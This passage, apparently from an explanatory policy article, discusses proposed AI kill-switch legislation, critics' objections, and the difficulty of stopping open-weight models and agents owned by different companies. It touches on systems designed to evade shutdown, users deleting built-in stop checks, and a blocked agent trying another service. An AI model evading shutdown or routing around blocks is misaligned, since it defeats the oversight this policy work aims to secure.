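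Critics doubt that legislators know what they would be mandating. Paul warned that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. Barlet worries about a switch with no clear standards for its use. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point doubts that a switch would work in an emergency, because AI also runs on phones, laptops and company networks, and someone would have to find all of it first. Axios adds that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

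Paul's objection is weaker against the Kill Switch Act, whose thresholds exclude nearly all companies, than against a mandate without limits. It still applies, because a small company's prescription checker may run on a large company's model and would stop if that model were shut down. Wilson's objection is harder to answer, and no amendment to these bills would remove it.

### Systems without a common controller

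Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. If the developer later takes down its own copy, the downloaded copies keep running. The Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to consider how a company releases its weights when updating the definitions of who is covered. But an order under the bill binds a company that operates the system, and the bill exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial use.

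The techniques described so far all depend on someone having authority over the workers. A person who runs an open-weight model on her own machine decides whether it checks leases or signed orders. The developer could build a check into the software it publishes, but the user could delete that check.

Publicly asking owners to shut down a dangerous model can stop most copies and still leave some running. Suppose 1,000 owners each run one copy, and each independently has a 99% chance of complying. On average ten copies keep running, and the chance that all 1,000 stop is about 0.004%. Going from 1,000 copies to ten may reduce the danger a lot if it comes from heavy use, but hardly at all if one copy can do the damage or start others.

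The same problem arises when agents with different owners work together. A travel company's agent might hire a hotel's agent, which asks a bank's agent to take a payment. Each company can stop its own agent, but if the travel company orders a stop, the other two may never hear of it and have no duty to obey. Contracts could require each company to pass on stop requests and act on them within a set time. The owners could also agree in advance on a one-way stop token that any of them could check. Both arrangements would cover only the owners who joined.

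Outside those agreements, only the services that agents need can still restrict them. A bank can refuse payments, a cloud company can close an account, and a website can block a program that misbehaves, all without knowing who owns the agent or where it runs. But each service protects only itself, so an agent blocked by one can try another.
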